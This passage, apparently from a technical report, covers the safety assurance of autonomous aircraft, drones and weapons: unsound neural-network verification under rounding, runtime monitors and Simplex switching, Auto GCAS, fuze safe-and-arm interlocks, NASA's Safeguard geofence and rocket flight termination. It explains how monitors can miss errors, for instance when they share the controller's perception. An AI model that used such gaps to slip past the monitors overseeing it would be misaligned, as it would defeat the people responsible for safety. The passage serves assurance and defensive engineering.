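Many verification tools model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. A network performs thousands or millions of such operations, and a different processor may do them in a different order.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding error can make a proof false. They searched systematically and found inputs that contradicted a tool's robustness claims about a trained network. They also designed networks that made another tool give wrong results. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding could make Reluplex's answers wrong. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), proving things about the full-precision network is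 the wrong goal, because the deployed computer runs a slightly different network. One remedy is to allow for the largest possible rounding error, but the looser bounds make some true properties impossible to prove.

The tools can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. The second-placed tool had none, although its developers had used an AI coding assistant to write it in two months. A clean competition record doesn't establish the soundness that DO-333 requires. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

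### A runway has no formula

Even a perfect verification tool needs a precisely stated property to prove. Stating one is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" is a set of limits on those numbers. The input to a landing camera's network is a grid of pixel values. We want to prove that if the image contains a runway, the network finds it, but nobody can write "the image contains a runway" as a condition on pixels. Such a condition would itself detect runways, leaving little need for the network.

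Recent work on landing has had to use a substitute. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) includes a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. The researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels so that current tools would be able to process them. They labelled an image as containing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 of the 1,024 pixels, and as not containing one if it covered less than one pixel. They left out everything in between. This gives clean labels but excludes cases a pilot might care about, such as a distant runway that covers ten pixels. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for automated landing, describes related work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who proved robustness guarantees for networks that locate key points in the image, from which other software calculates the aircraft's position.

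Robustness around a photograph is a much weaker property than the one we want. Suppose the runway has a brightness of 200 and the grass beside it 80. If the camera moves enough to shift the edge by one pixel, some pixels change by 120, whereas a typical proof allows changes of only one or two. The proof therefore covers faint noise on one photograph but not the view a moment later.

Researchers can instead calculate how the pixels change when the camera moves. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses this method for indoor scenes, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers that distance in about a seventh of a microsecond, so the proofs would have to handle far larger movements to cover an approach.

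The most ambitious approach is to put a *generative image model* in front of the network. Researchers train a second network to generate what the camera would see from a given position, then join the two networks and verify them as one. The taxiing system in the table works this way, and its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can therefore write properties in metres and degrees. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about the system, with 59 proofs and one violation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) continue this line of work.

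The proof then holds for every image the generator can draw. It holds for the real camera only if the generator can draw every image the camera might capture, and two numbers can't describe every combination of glare, snow, tyre marks and parked vehicles. In another set of competition questions, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof of this kind shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

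*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines a landing network's internal features and tries to separate those that represent the geometry of the scene from those that reflect incidental style. This is closer to an inspection than a proof, but it could reveal that a network relies on the wrong cues.

Developers can also restrict the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. A system that lands only on three known runways in clear daylight has to handle far fewer images, and a generator is more likely to cover them. *LARD 2.0* notes that work on vision-based landing rarely defines this domain in detail. Some restrictions are easy to enforce, such as the minimum speed in Bak and Tran's proof, because the aircraft can measure its speed. "Clear daylight with visible markings" is harder to enforce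 because it depends on what the images show, so a person or another piece of software has to judge whether each flight meets it.

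## Watching the autonomy in flight and taking over from it

Proofs and tests end before take-off, and they may not cover every condition that arises in flight. One answer is *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor checks the complex controller during the flight and switches to a safe one when needed. The main argument for it is that the monitor is small enough to verify. Engineers can prove a three-line pitch limit correct and test every branch of it to level A. They can't do that for a network with millions of weights, but they may not have to if every command from the network must first pass a similarly simple check.

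*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) argues that checking an aircraft during flight takes less computation than a proof made beforehand, which has to cover every state the aircraft might reach. If each variable needs 100 grid points, six variables need 100⁶, or a trillion. The flight follows a single path through those states, and a path about as long as one variable's range needs only about 100 points.

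### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a trusted controller that is simpler and less capable, a monitor, and a switch. Many times a second, they go through the same steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
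2. The monitor takes the vehicle's position and speed and works out where the command could lead.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the switch disconnects the complex controller, and the trusted one brakes, climbs or holds position.

Sha's aviation example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new main flight controller and a secondary controller that used the simpler control laws of the older 747. The main controller could be as complex as Boeing wanted, provided it kept the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller could handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same layout for drones and vehicles that use large language and vision models.

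The safety argument depends on step 3. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle inside the *safe set*, the states that break no safety rule. Switching when the vehicle is about to leave that set is usually too late.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². To stop in time it needs:

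20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s needs 60 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the boundary it has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to act at 65 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel another 2 metres between checks. Speed matters most, because the braking distance grows with its square. At 30 m/s the same drone needs 127.5 metres to stop, before any allowance for error.

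The trusted controller also needs a safe manoeuvre to perform. A multirotor drone can stop and hover, but an aeroplane can't, so its trusted controller needs a climb or a turn that stays safe for as long as it lasts. In some emergencies there may be no such manoeuvre.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor can also correct commands gradually instead of switching all at once. For this, engineers use a *control barrier function*, B, which gives every state a number. The number is negative in every unsafe state, and the vehicle must start where it is zero or more. For the drone, leaving out the reaction time and position error, B can be the distance to the boundary minus the braking distance (speed² ÷ 8). The software accepts only commands that satisfy

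rate of change of B ≥ −k × B

where k is a positive constant chosen by the designer. When B is large it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so B never becomes negative.

Suppose k is 0.5 per second and the drone is flying at a steady 20 m/s, so that B falls by 20 metres every second. When the drone is 100 metres away, B is 50 metres and the rule permits a fall of 25 metres per second, so the drone may keep its speed. At 70 metres, B is 20 metres and the permitted fall is only 10 metres per second, so the drone has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. Full braking at 4 m/s² would hold B constant.

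Finding a suitable B is much harder for a real aircraft, with wind, limited control forces and a dozen variables. Some researchers train a neural network to represent B, which makes the safety argument depend on a learned component again. Henzinger and colleagues accept this and check the learned function during the flight. At each moment, their monitor calculates every state the vehicle could soon reach and verifies the function only for those states.

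A monitor that observes the vehicle at a fixed interval must finish each check within one interval and look ahead by the time needed for a safe response plus two intervals. One interval covers the time the check takes to run, and the other covers the flight until the next result. The drone above needs 5.5 seconds to react and stop. With observations every 0.1 seconds, its monitor would have to verify the next 5.7 seconds of possible flight in under 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task and report that it added little computing time. The guarantee assumes that the monitor uses a correct limit on how far the vehicle can move during the look-ahead time.

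### How much margin

Adding a generous margin for anything the designers forgot makes the monitor interrupt more flights that were going well. Suppose the drone's autonomy always turns back by itself and starts braking 90 metres from the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A monitor that takes over at 65 metres will interrupt about 6 approaches in 1,000, compared with 67 at 75 metres and 309 at 85 metres. Almost all of these takeovers are needless, because the drone needs only about 50 metres once it starts braking.

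Needless takeovers can do harm. Sudden braking may put a drone in the path of the aircraft behind it, and operators who lose enough missions to false alarms will look for a way to turn the monitor off. Designers can reduce the problem by making the system measure position more accurately or react faster, so that it needs a smaller margin.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended in 2021 to aircraft in general, turns the Simplex design into requirements. Developers must define in advance the limits that the complex function may not exceed, check the data that the monitor relies on, and provide one or more recovery functions for the switch to select. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions need the level of assurance that the hazard calls for, and a fault in the complex function must not be able to disable them. The complex function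 can have less assurance because it is monitored, although regulators and engineers disagree about how much less.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The best evidence that such a system works in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014. It guards against a human pilot's mistakes rather than a learned controller's, but the design is much the same. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

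The system predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and known performance, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does this at the last possible moment, and the pilot can override it.

The developers deliberately made the system act this late. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their job, and an unexpected 5 g pull during an attack could cause an accident or leave the aircraft exposed.

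A fixed minimum height would not work, because the height needed to recover depends so much on the dive. At a constant speed, with the wings already level, a 5 g pull-up loses:

height = (speed² ÷ 9.81) × ln( (5 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ 4 )

At 250 m/s, recovery from a 60-degree dive takes about 750 metres, while recovery from a 10-degree dive takes about 24 metres. A system that always pulled up at 750 metres would make low flying impossible, and one that always waited until 24 metres would act too late to recover from a steep dive.

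Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The system has also saved lives in service. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes one case involving an F-22, which has a different version of the system. Another Popular Science article describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The system engaged about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to recover their aircraft.

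The most recent count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes it to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, who announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type.

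These counts involve some judgement. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. The counts also lack a nuisance rate (needless pull-ups per flight hour), so they show that the system acts when it should but don't measure how well it keeps to "do not impede". The US Navy seems satisfied with the balance, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that it will begin fitting the system to two of its own jet types.

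### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. It became the first jet in which machine-learning agents flew dogfights against human pilots, in a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with engagements against a crewed F-16. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes the two aircraft coming within half a mile of each other at 1,200 mph.

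Engineers encoded safety rules for the agents in software, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they sometimes changed the flight control software within a day. Two safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agent with a switch that worked independently of it. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the lack of such independent control was one reason for the earlier prohibition on machine learning. The pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, and DARPA says the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

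This is encouraging, but it shows little about how well the safety pilots would work as a backstop, because they did not need to intervene. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two aircraft close a half-mile gap in 1.5 seconds. A person would need much of that time to notice a bad manoeuvre and press the switch, so in close passes protection had to come mainly from the encoded rules and from keeping the aircraft far enough apart. The flights also showed why the rules need testing in the air. DARPA (2023) acknowledged some differences between the first live flights and the simulations, although it reported no major problems.

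In April 2026 a learned agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. A parallel programme installed an agent from a different supplier and evaluated safety rules meant to keep any agent within limits set by the operator. Rules that work with any agent are valuable because the learned part may change every few weeks. Ryan doesn't say how often the rules intervened.

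DARPA and the Air Force have since flown a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, and that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged.

### Can anyone trust the monitor's code?

With containment, the safety case depends on showing that the monitor is correct, so a bug there matters more than a bug in the controller. NASA researchers write monitors in Copilot, a small language for describing how measurements should behave over time. For the drone, a monitor could be one line that calls the braking function whenever the distance to the boundary is less than the stopping distance. Copilot translates that line into C, the language used for most flight software, so an auditor has to trust the translation.

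Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves each translation correct. It shows that the Copilot description and the C program start in matching states, and that if they match at one step, they match at the next. Both therefore raise the same alarms at every step, for any input and any length of flight. The tool also checks that the C code cannot crash. The proof is feasible because the generated code has no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory.

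While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot itself, including unsafe use of memory. In one bug, the function that returns the sign of a number was defined in Copilot to give 0 for an input of 0, but the C code gave 1. A monitor that used the sign to tell whether a drone was moving towards a boundary could therefore classify a hovering drone as approaching. The Copilot developers have fixed all the bugs.

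NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. For another monitor, which checks whether two aircraft are too close, the tool completed the main proof in less than a second.

Scott and colleagues still have to trust the compiler that turns C into machine code, the tool's model of what C programs do, and the hand-written functions that respond to an alarm. By default, the tool does not calculate with decimal numbers. It proves that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding leaves the answer correct. The proof also cannot show that 60 metres was the right distance to set in the monitor.

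### Checking a landing camera

Distance to a boundary is easy to measure, but monitoring a network that finds a runway in an image is harder because the monitor must recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The network's own confidence is an unreliable check because, as Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU*, it shares all the network's blind spots.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use geometry instead, adapting a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates its likely error for each. The monitor then works as follows:

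1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that position.
3. Compare these points with the network's corners, allowing for the estimated errors.
4. Reject the result if the mismatch is too large.

The four runway corners give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, so the monitor can use the two extra numbers to check for inconsistency. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fitted both the correct corners and the wrong ones, so the mismatch was large and the monitor detected it.

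The researchers trained the system on 10,093 images and evaluated it on 1,261 others. The most accurate of their three networks located the corners to within half a pixel on average. They tested the error estimates and the monitor on a different network, which was off by 0.8 pixels on average. That network's estimates of its own error were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. When they introduced the 184-metre error into the evaluation images, the mismatch scores were clearly separate from normal ones. This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of large error. Smaller errors would be harder to separate, and the team says real-world images need further study.

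The threshold in step 4 has the same problem as the drone's margin. Suppose the designers accept a false alarm on one image in 1,000. The system processes at least 30 images a second, so if the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about every 33 seconds. A practical system would have to wait for several bad images in a row, which would delay its response to a real fault.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor can miss errors that are related across the four corners. If the network shifts all the corners to the right by the same amount, the result looks almost the same as if the aircraft had turned slightly to the left, so the monitor finds a position that fits and accepts it. For small errors, six of the eight independent ways in which the corners can be wrong look like a different aircraft position or orientation. Marking more points on the runway would give the monitor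 more measurements to check but would not remove those six. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

### When the monitor shares the controller's perception

The same difficulty arises whenever the monitor gets its picture of the world from the component it guards. Suppose a delivery drone must stay 30 metres away from people, and its camera network misses a child standing in deep shade. If the monitor takes its list of people from that network, it will calculate that the nearest person is far away and let the drone continue. This can happen even if the monitor's code has been proved correct and its braking distance is exactly right. A second network may not help much if its developers trained it on the same images, because those images may include too few children in shade.

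Auto GCAS avoids the worst of this because it uses a stored terrain map, which is unaffected when the pilot blacks out. But it still depends on other onboard equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the jet's lack of Auto GCAS. He said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

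For many rules, engineers can give the monitor a separate source of information. Radar can measure the distance to an obstacle that a camera missed, and satellite navigation can show that a position estimate from a landing camera is wrong. Other rules may have no separate measurement. No simple sensor can tell a soldier from a farmer, so a monitor for a rule that depends on that distinction would need a learned component of its own.

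## Hardware interlocks on weapons and drones

A monitor written in software can fail along with the computer it runs on. A *hardware interlock* is a physical device that blocks a dangerous action until set conditions hold, whatever the software commands. In a microwave oven, the door operates switches in the power circuit, so the oven can't heat with the door open even if the control chip signals it to start. On a weapon, the interlock sits between the explosive and whatever could set it off. If a targeting program sends a firing command by mistake, the command has no effect unless the interlock's conditions have already been met.

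### Where interlocks rank

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. AcqNotes, a guide to US defence purchasing, reproduces the ranking. For a drone that carries an explosive charge to bring down other drones, it might work out like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. The drone could carry a net instead of an explosive.
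2. Alter the design to reduce the risk, for example with a smaller charge.
3. Add engineered features or devices. Interlocks belong here.
4. Provide warning devices, such as a light that shows when the charge is armed.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The crew could learn to stand 50 metres back.

An interlock ranks above warnings and training because it still works when the crew is tired or in a hurry, but below the net because the explosive is still on board. A briefing on the standard from NDIA, a US defence industry association, says that the lowest probability grade applies only to hazards that are no longer present, so training and warnings can't justify it. Adding an interlock doesn't qualify a hazard for that grade either, so engineers have to estimate how often the interlock will fail.

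### Two locks in an artillery shell

The main charge of a shell is hard to set off. A small, sensitive detonator has to start the explosion, which then passes through a chain of less sensitive explosives. The *fuze* controls when this happens, and its *safe-and-arm device* prevents it until the shell is well clear of the gun. In a common mechanical design, a slider holds the detonator out of line with the next explosive, so that if the detonator fires early, its blast hits a metal barrier. Two locks hold the slider in place:

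1. The acceleration in the barrel pushes a weight back against a spring, which releases the first lock.
2. The shell's spin throws the second lock outwards.
3. The slider begins to move, but clockwork slows it until the shell has travelled a safe distance.
4. The detonator lines up with the next explosive, and the shell is armed.

The locks respond to different physical conditions, which fuze engineers call *environments*, because an accident may produce one of them. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a violent jolt but very little spin, and one that rolls down a ramp spins without the jolt. Missiles and bombs spin less, so their second lock may respond to airflow instead. According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024), most fuzes up to the First World War relied on one safety mechanism, and the requirement for two independent environments was introduced with the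 fuzes of the Second World War.

The two environments must be substantially different. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different environments under guidelines from the Army's fuze safety board, in a briefing that NDIA hosts. A fuze can calculate velocity by adding up acceleration over time, so one faulty accelerometer could release both locks.

The US standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316, which is closely related to NATO's STANAG 4187. Its current edition, F, dates from 2017, and SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) records its renewal in February 2023. Redington gives these limits for launched munitions:

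| Phase | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

*Safe separation* is the distance at which an explosion would pose an acceptable risk to the people who launched the weapon. The limits apply per fuze, unlike the hourly limits for airliners. If an army bought two million fuzes that exactly met the first limit, it should expect two of them to arm in storage, in transport or during loading.

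*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes edition F's definition of "armed", which is stricter than the everyday meaning. A fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the probability of the explosion getting past the barrier reaches 0.5%, at 95% confidence. A fuze whose slider has moved only part of the way can therefore count as armed long before it would work reliably.

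### Assuming that the software will fail

Engineers calculate most of these probabilities with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident. When several independent faults must all occur, their probabilities multiply. Redington reports that the Army's fuze board treats the failure probability of software as close to 100%. Suppose a targeting program sends a false firing signal, and each of two hardware locks wrongly opens in one weapon in 1,000:

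1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The weapon meets the limit even though the calculation gives the software no credit, so nobody has to analyse how the program might fail, whether it is ten lines long or a neural network with a billion weights. For the period before arming, this is a very good answer to the difficulty of certifying learned components. Redington allows the software analysis to be skipped only when a reliable hardware barrier prevents the software from causing an explosion by itself and the calculated result still meets the limit.

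The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates for the locks. Redington warns that an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point, because people and unforeseen interactions cause failures that no one put in the diagram. In one case from his 40-year career, certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

### When software reads the conditions

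Many newer fuzes have no moving barrier. They use only explosives that are hard to set off, and their *initiator*, the part that starts the explosion, needs a sharp pulse of more than 500 volts. The fuze is safe as long as it can't build up that voltage. Janow, then chair of the Army's fuze board, set out the planned rules for these fuzes in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). The rules require at least two safety features to control at least three breaks in the energy supply, using at least two separate logic devices.

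At least one break must be static and at least one dynamic. A static break is a switch that closes and stays closed. A dynamic break must keep switching on and off to build up the firing voltage, so the voltage never builds if the break jams open or closed.

Electronic logic now decides when to close these breaks, which brings back some of the problems the hardware was meant to avoid. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) describes the US military's rules for limiting these problems. Each safety feature must use the simplest device that can practically do the job, and the device must not be reprogrammable. If every feature uses logic, at least two must use different kinds of device. Power should reach the safety logic as late in the launch as practical, because an electronic fuze can't arm without power. It would be very hard to make a neural network meet these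 rules, because it is far from the simplest device and its developers could not document everything it might do.

The source of an interlock's information matters as much as its logic. In one example from Lalbahadur's quiz, a missile's guidance computer sends the fuze a message that it has measured an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. The quiz treats this proposal as invalid, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. A bug could make the guidance computer send the same message while the missile sat in a warehouse. The acceleration itself is an excellent physical condition, because a missile that accelerated like that from rest would reach about 785 m/s and travel about 3 km, which no handling accident could imitate.

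If both safety features relied on that computer, the board's assumption about software would change the earlier calculation to 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The analysis could then count no protection from the physical switches. Under the rules Janow describes, any software that helps to enable a safety feature and is not isolated from the rest of the weapon becomes part of the fuze. Its developers must then analyse and test it in detail, and explain to the review board why they could not isolate it. So the rules allow such software in an interlock, but the interlock then loses its main advantage, which is that the complicated software does not need examining.

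Small attack drones make this harder. A quadcopter takes off gently, and dropping it into a truck may jolt it more than any launch. Height or distance from the operator would be a better sign that it is in flight, but measuring either usually takes a sensor and some software. US weapons boards are also under pressure to move quickly. A briefing by the Defense Standardization Program (2026) cites a 2025 order that requires them to answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days, and lists separate guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the National Armaments Consortium, an industry group, is trying to standardise drone fuzes. This could help because the boards could examine one design thoroughly instead of a new one for every drone.

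### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons need protection against fires and crashes as well as false commands. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many non-nuclear parts of US weapons, developed the first *strong links* in the 1960s. According to Sandia Lab News (2013), the premise is that a weapon must always work when needed and never otherwise.

A barrier surrounds the parts that could start a detonation and keeps out electrical energy. A switch in that barrier, called the strong link, closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals. Sandia National Laboratories calls this principle *incompatibility*, meaning the use of energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. One pattern represents a human decision to use the weapon, and another shows that the weapon has followed the expected flight path. If a pattern consisted of 24 pulses,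 each long or short, random pulses would match it about once in 17 million attempts. A computer that stored the whole pattern could still send it in error, so the pattern protects best when part of it has to come from outside the weapon.

A severe fire could destroy the barrier or the strong link, so designers also include a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under heat or impact. Suppose the barrier holds up to 600°C and the weak link fails at 200°C. A fire would then disable the weapon well before stray electricity could get in. The weak link must fail first, so designers have to consider fires that heat one side of the weapon faster than the other.

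Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes that passive features like these allow safety claims of one in a million or one in a billion without underground nuclear tests and with only limited other testing. These claims rest mainly on the physics of the materials, which engineers can study one part at a time. Sandia also requires the layers of protection to have independent causes of failure, and gives its safety assessors separate funding and managers.

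### Switches that need a person

Crewed combat aircraft have simpler interlocks. The *master arm switch* connects power to the weapon-release circuits, and the pilot normally leaves it off until near the target. *Release consent* is a separate action. In some bombing modes, the pilot holds down a button while the computer calculates the right moment, and the bomb drops only if the button is still down. A *weight-on-wheels switch* on the landing gear blocks release while the aircraft is on the ground, which protects the ground crew if someone presses the wrong button.

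The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition of the fuze standard, required switches on the fuzing system to be designed to minimise unintended operation. A typical solution is a hinged cover over the switch, so that the operator has to make two deliberate movements.

On an uncrewed aircraft, the operator's consent arrives by radio, and software usually decodes it. A fault in that software could register consent that the operator never gave. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the consent signal its own receiver, which closes a physical switch only when it gets the correct code, so that the mission computer can request a release but not authorise it.

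### After arming

The failure limits for fuzes apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. For example, a *loitering munition*, a weapon that circles over an area and searches for a target, might arm 20 seconds after launch and then search for half an hour. Its safe-and-arm device protects the launch crew for those 20 seconds. If its neural network later mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the armed fuze will still detonate the warhead as designed.

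Delaying arming until the final dive would make a crash during the search less dangerous, but it would not prevent an attack on an unlawful target, because launch acceleration, airflow and height are the same whether the target is lawful or unlawful. Release consent can help if the operator gives it for a specific target and has a reliable view of that target. An operator who sees only a box labelled "armoured vehicle" is mostly approving the network's classification.

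Hardware can still limit some of the harm after a weapon is armed. Edition E of the standard required electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or reaching the end of their armed life. In Janow's outline of edition F, a requirement to drain it as quickly as practical replaces the 30-minute limit. Draining the energy makes an unexploded weapon less likely to go off later, but its explosive remains.

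### Safeguard

For a delivery or survey drone, the dangerous energy is in the motors, and an interlock can cut it off during flight. NASA's Langley Research Center built a unit called Safeguard to do this when a drone is about to leave its permitted area. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues illustrate the problem with an uncrewed aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Their map also marks Bergen Peak in Colorado, about 1,000 km away. Small drones often use off-the-shelf parts and open-source software, and Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, point out that the reliability of these is hard to assure. Safeguard works separately from them:

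1. Before the flight, the operator loads the boundaries and other limits, such as a maximum height.
2. During the flight, Safeguard calculates the drone's position with its own satellite receiver.
3. It predicts whether the drone is about to cross a boundary.
4. If so, it prompts the drone to stop and find another route, or to land.
5. If that fails, it cuts the power.

Unlike the fourth step, the fifth does not need a working autopilot. The unit that performs it needs its own power supply, or an electrical fault in the drone could disable both the unit and the autopilot.

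Safeguard's decisions still come from software, although MathWorks' *NASA’s new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas* quotes NASA as saying that it formally verified the models behind the boundary algorithms. A proof has to cover every position of the drone, including those where a simple geometric check can fail. A common way to check whether a point lies inside a boundary is to draw a line outwards from it and count the edges the line crosses. The count is odd if the point is inside and even if it is outside. If the permitted area is a diamond with the drone at its centre, a line drawn straight to the right passes through a corner, where two edges meet. A careless program counts two crossings, wrongly classifies the drone as outside and cuts its power.

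NASA tested the cut-off by letting a drone cross into a no-fly zone. Clarksville Online reports that Safeguard ended the flight from nearly 100 feet. The drone fell into a safety net, and NASA described it as damaged but potentially repairable. Young, Dill and colleagues (2017) also ran many randomised simulations and flew the system on several types of aircraft. The drop shows that the cut-off works on a real drone, but one deliberate crossing isn't enough to estimate how often Safeguard would miss a violation or wrongly end a flight.

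Accounts differ on how far Safeguard depends on GPS. MathWorks says the system overcomes that dependence, while DroneBelow (2018), summarising the paper by Dill and colleagues, says the unit gets its position from a built-in high-grade GPS. A second receiver protects against a fault in the first, but much less against jamming, which can block the signals to both.

Cutting the power also leaves the drone falling. A fall from 100 feet takes about 2.5 seconds, and a drone moving at 20 m/s could travel another 50 metres horizontally before it lands. From 400 feet, the distance is about 100 metres. Safeguard has to allow for that distance, and the ground below has to be clear of people. Rocket destruct systems require the same kind of calculation, with debris that can travel many kilometres.

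## Autonomous flight termination on rockets

Launch sites have long destroyed rockets that veer off course, since an errant rocket can carry tonnes of propellant towards a town. An officer on the ground used to give the command, but at the main American launch sites an onboard unit now usually makes the decision. The unit has no learned component. It compares the rocket's position and speed with written mission rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit ends the flight by firing explosive charges or shutting off the engines.

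The autonomous flight termination system is itself the independent safeguard, so on an uncrewed flight nothing else on board will correct its errors.

An autonomous flight termination system's most important measurement is the *predicted impact point*, where the rocket would hit the ground if its engines stopped now. Before launch, safety staff map a *destruct line* that this point must not cross. The line must be far enough from towns that if the rocket is destroyed when its predicted impact point reaches the line, the debris will fall short of them.

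### From an officer to an onboard unit

Under the older arrangement, radars and radio receivers track the rocket while an officer watches the results on a display. To end the flight, the officer sends a command through a powerful transmitter, and a receiver on the rocket fires the charges. NASA's 2019 presentation *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* estimates that removing the officer saves 3 to 5 seconds. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article about one manufacturer of onboard units, says the time taken to send the command leaves the officer only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and that a hurried officer may destroy a rocket unnecessarily.

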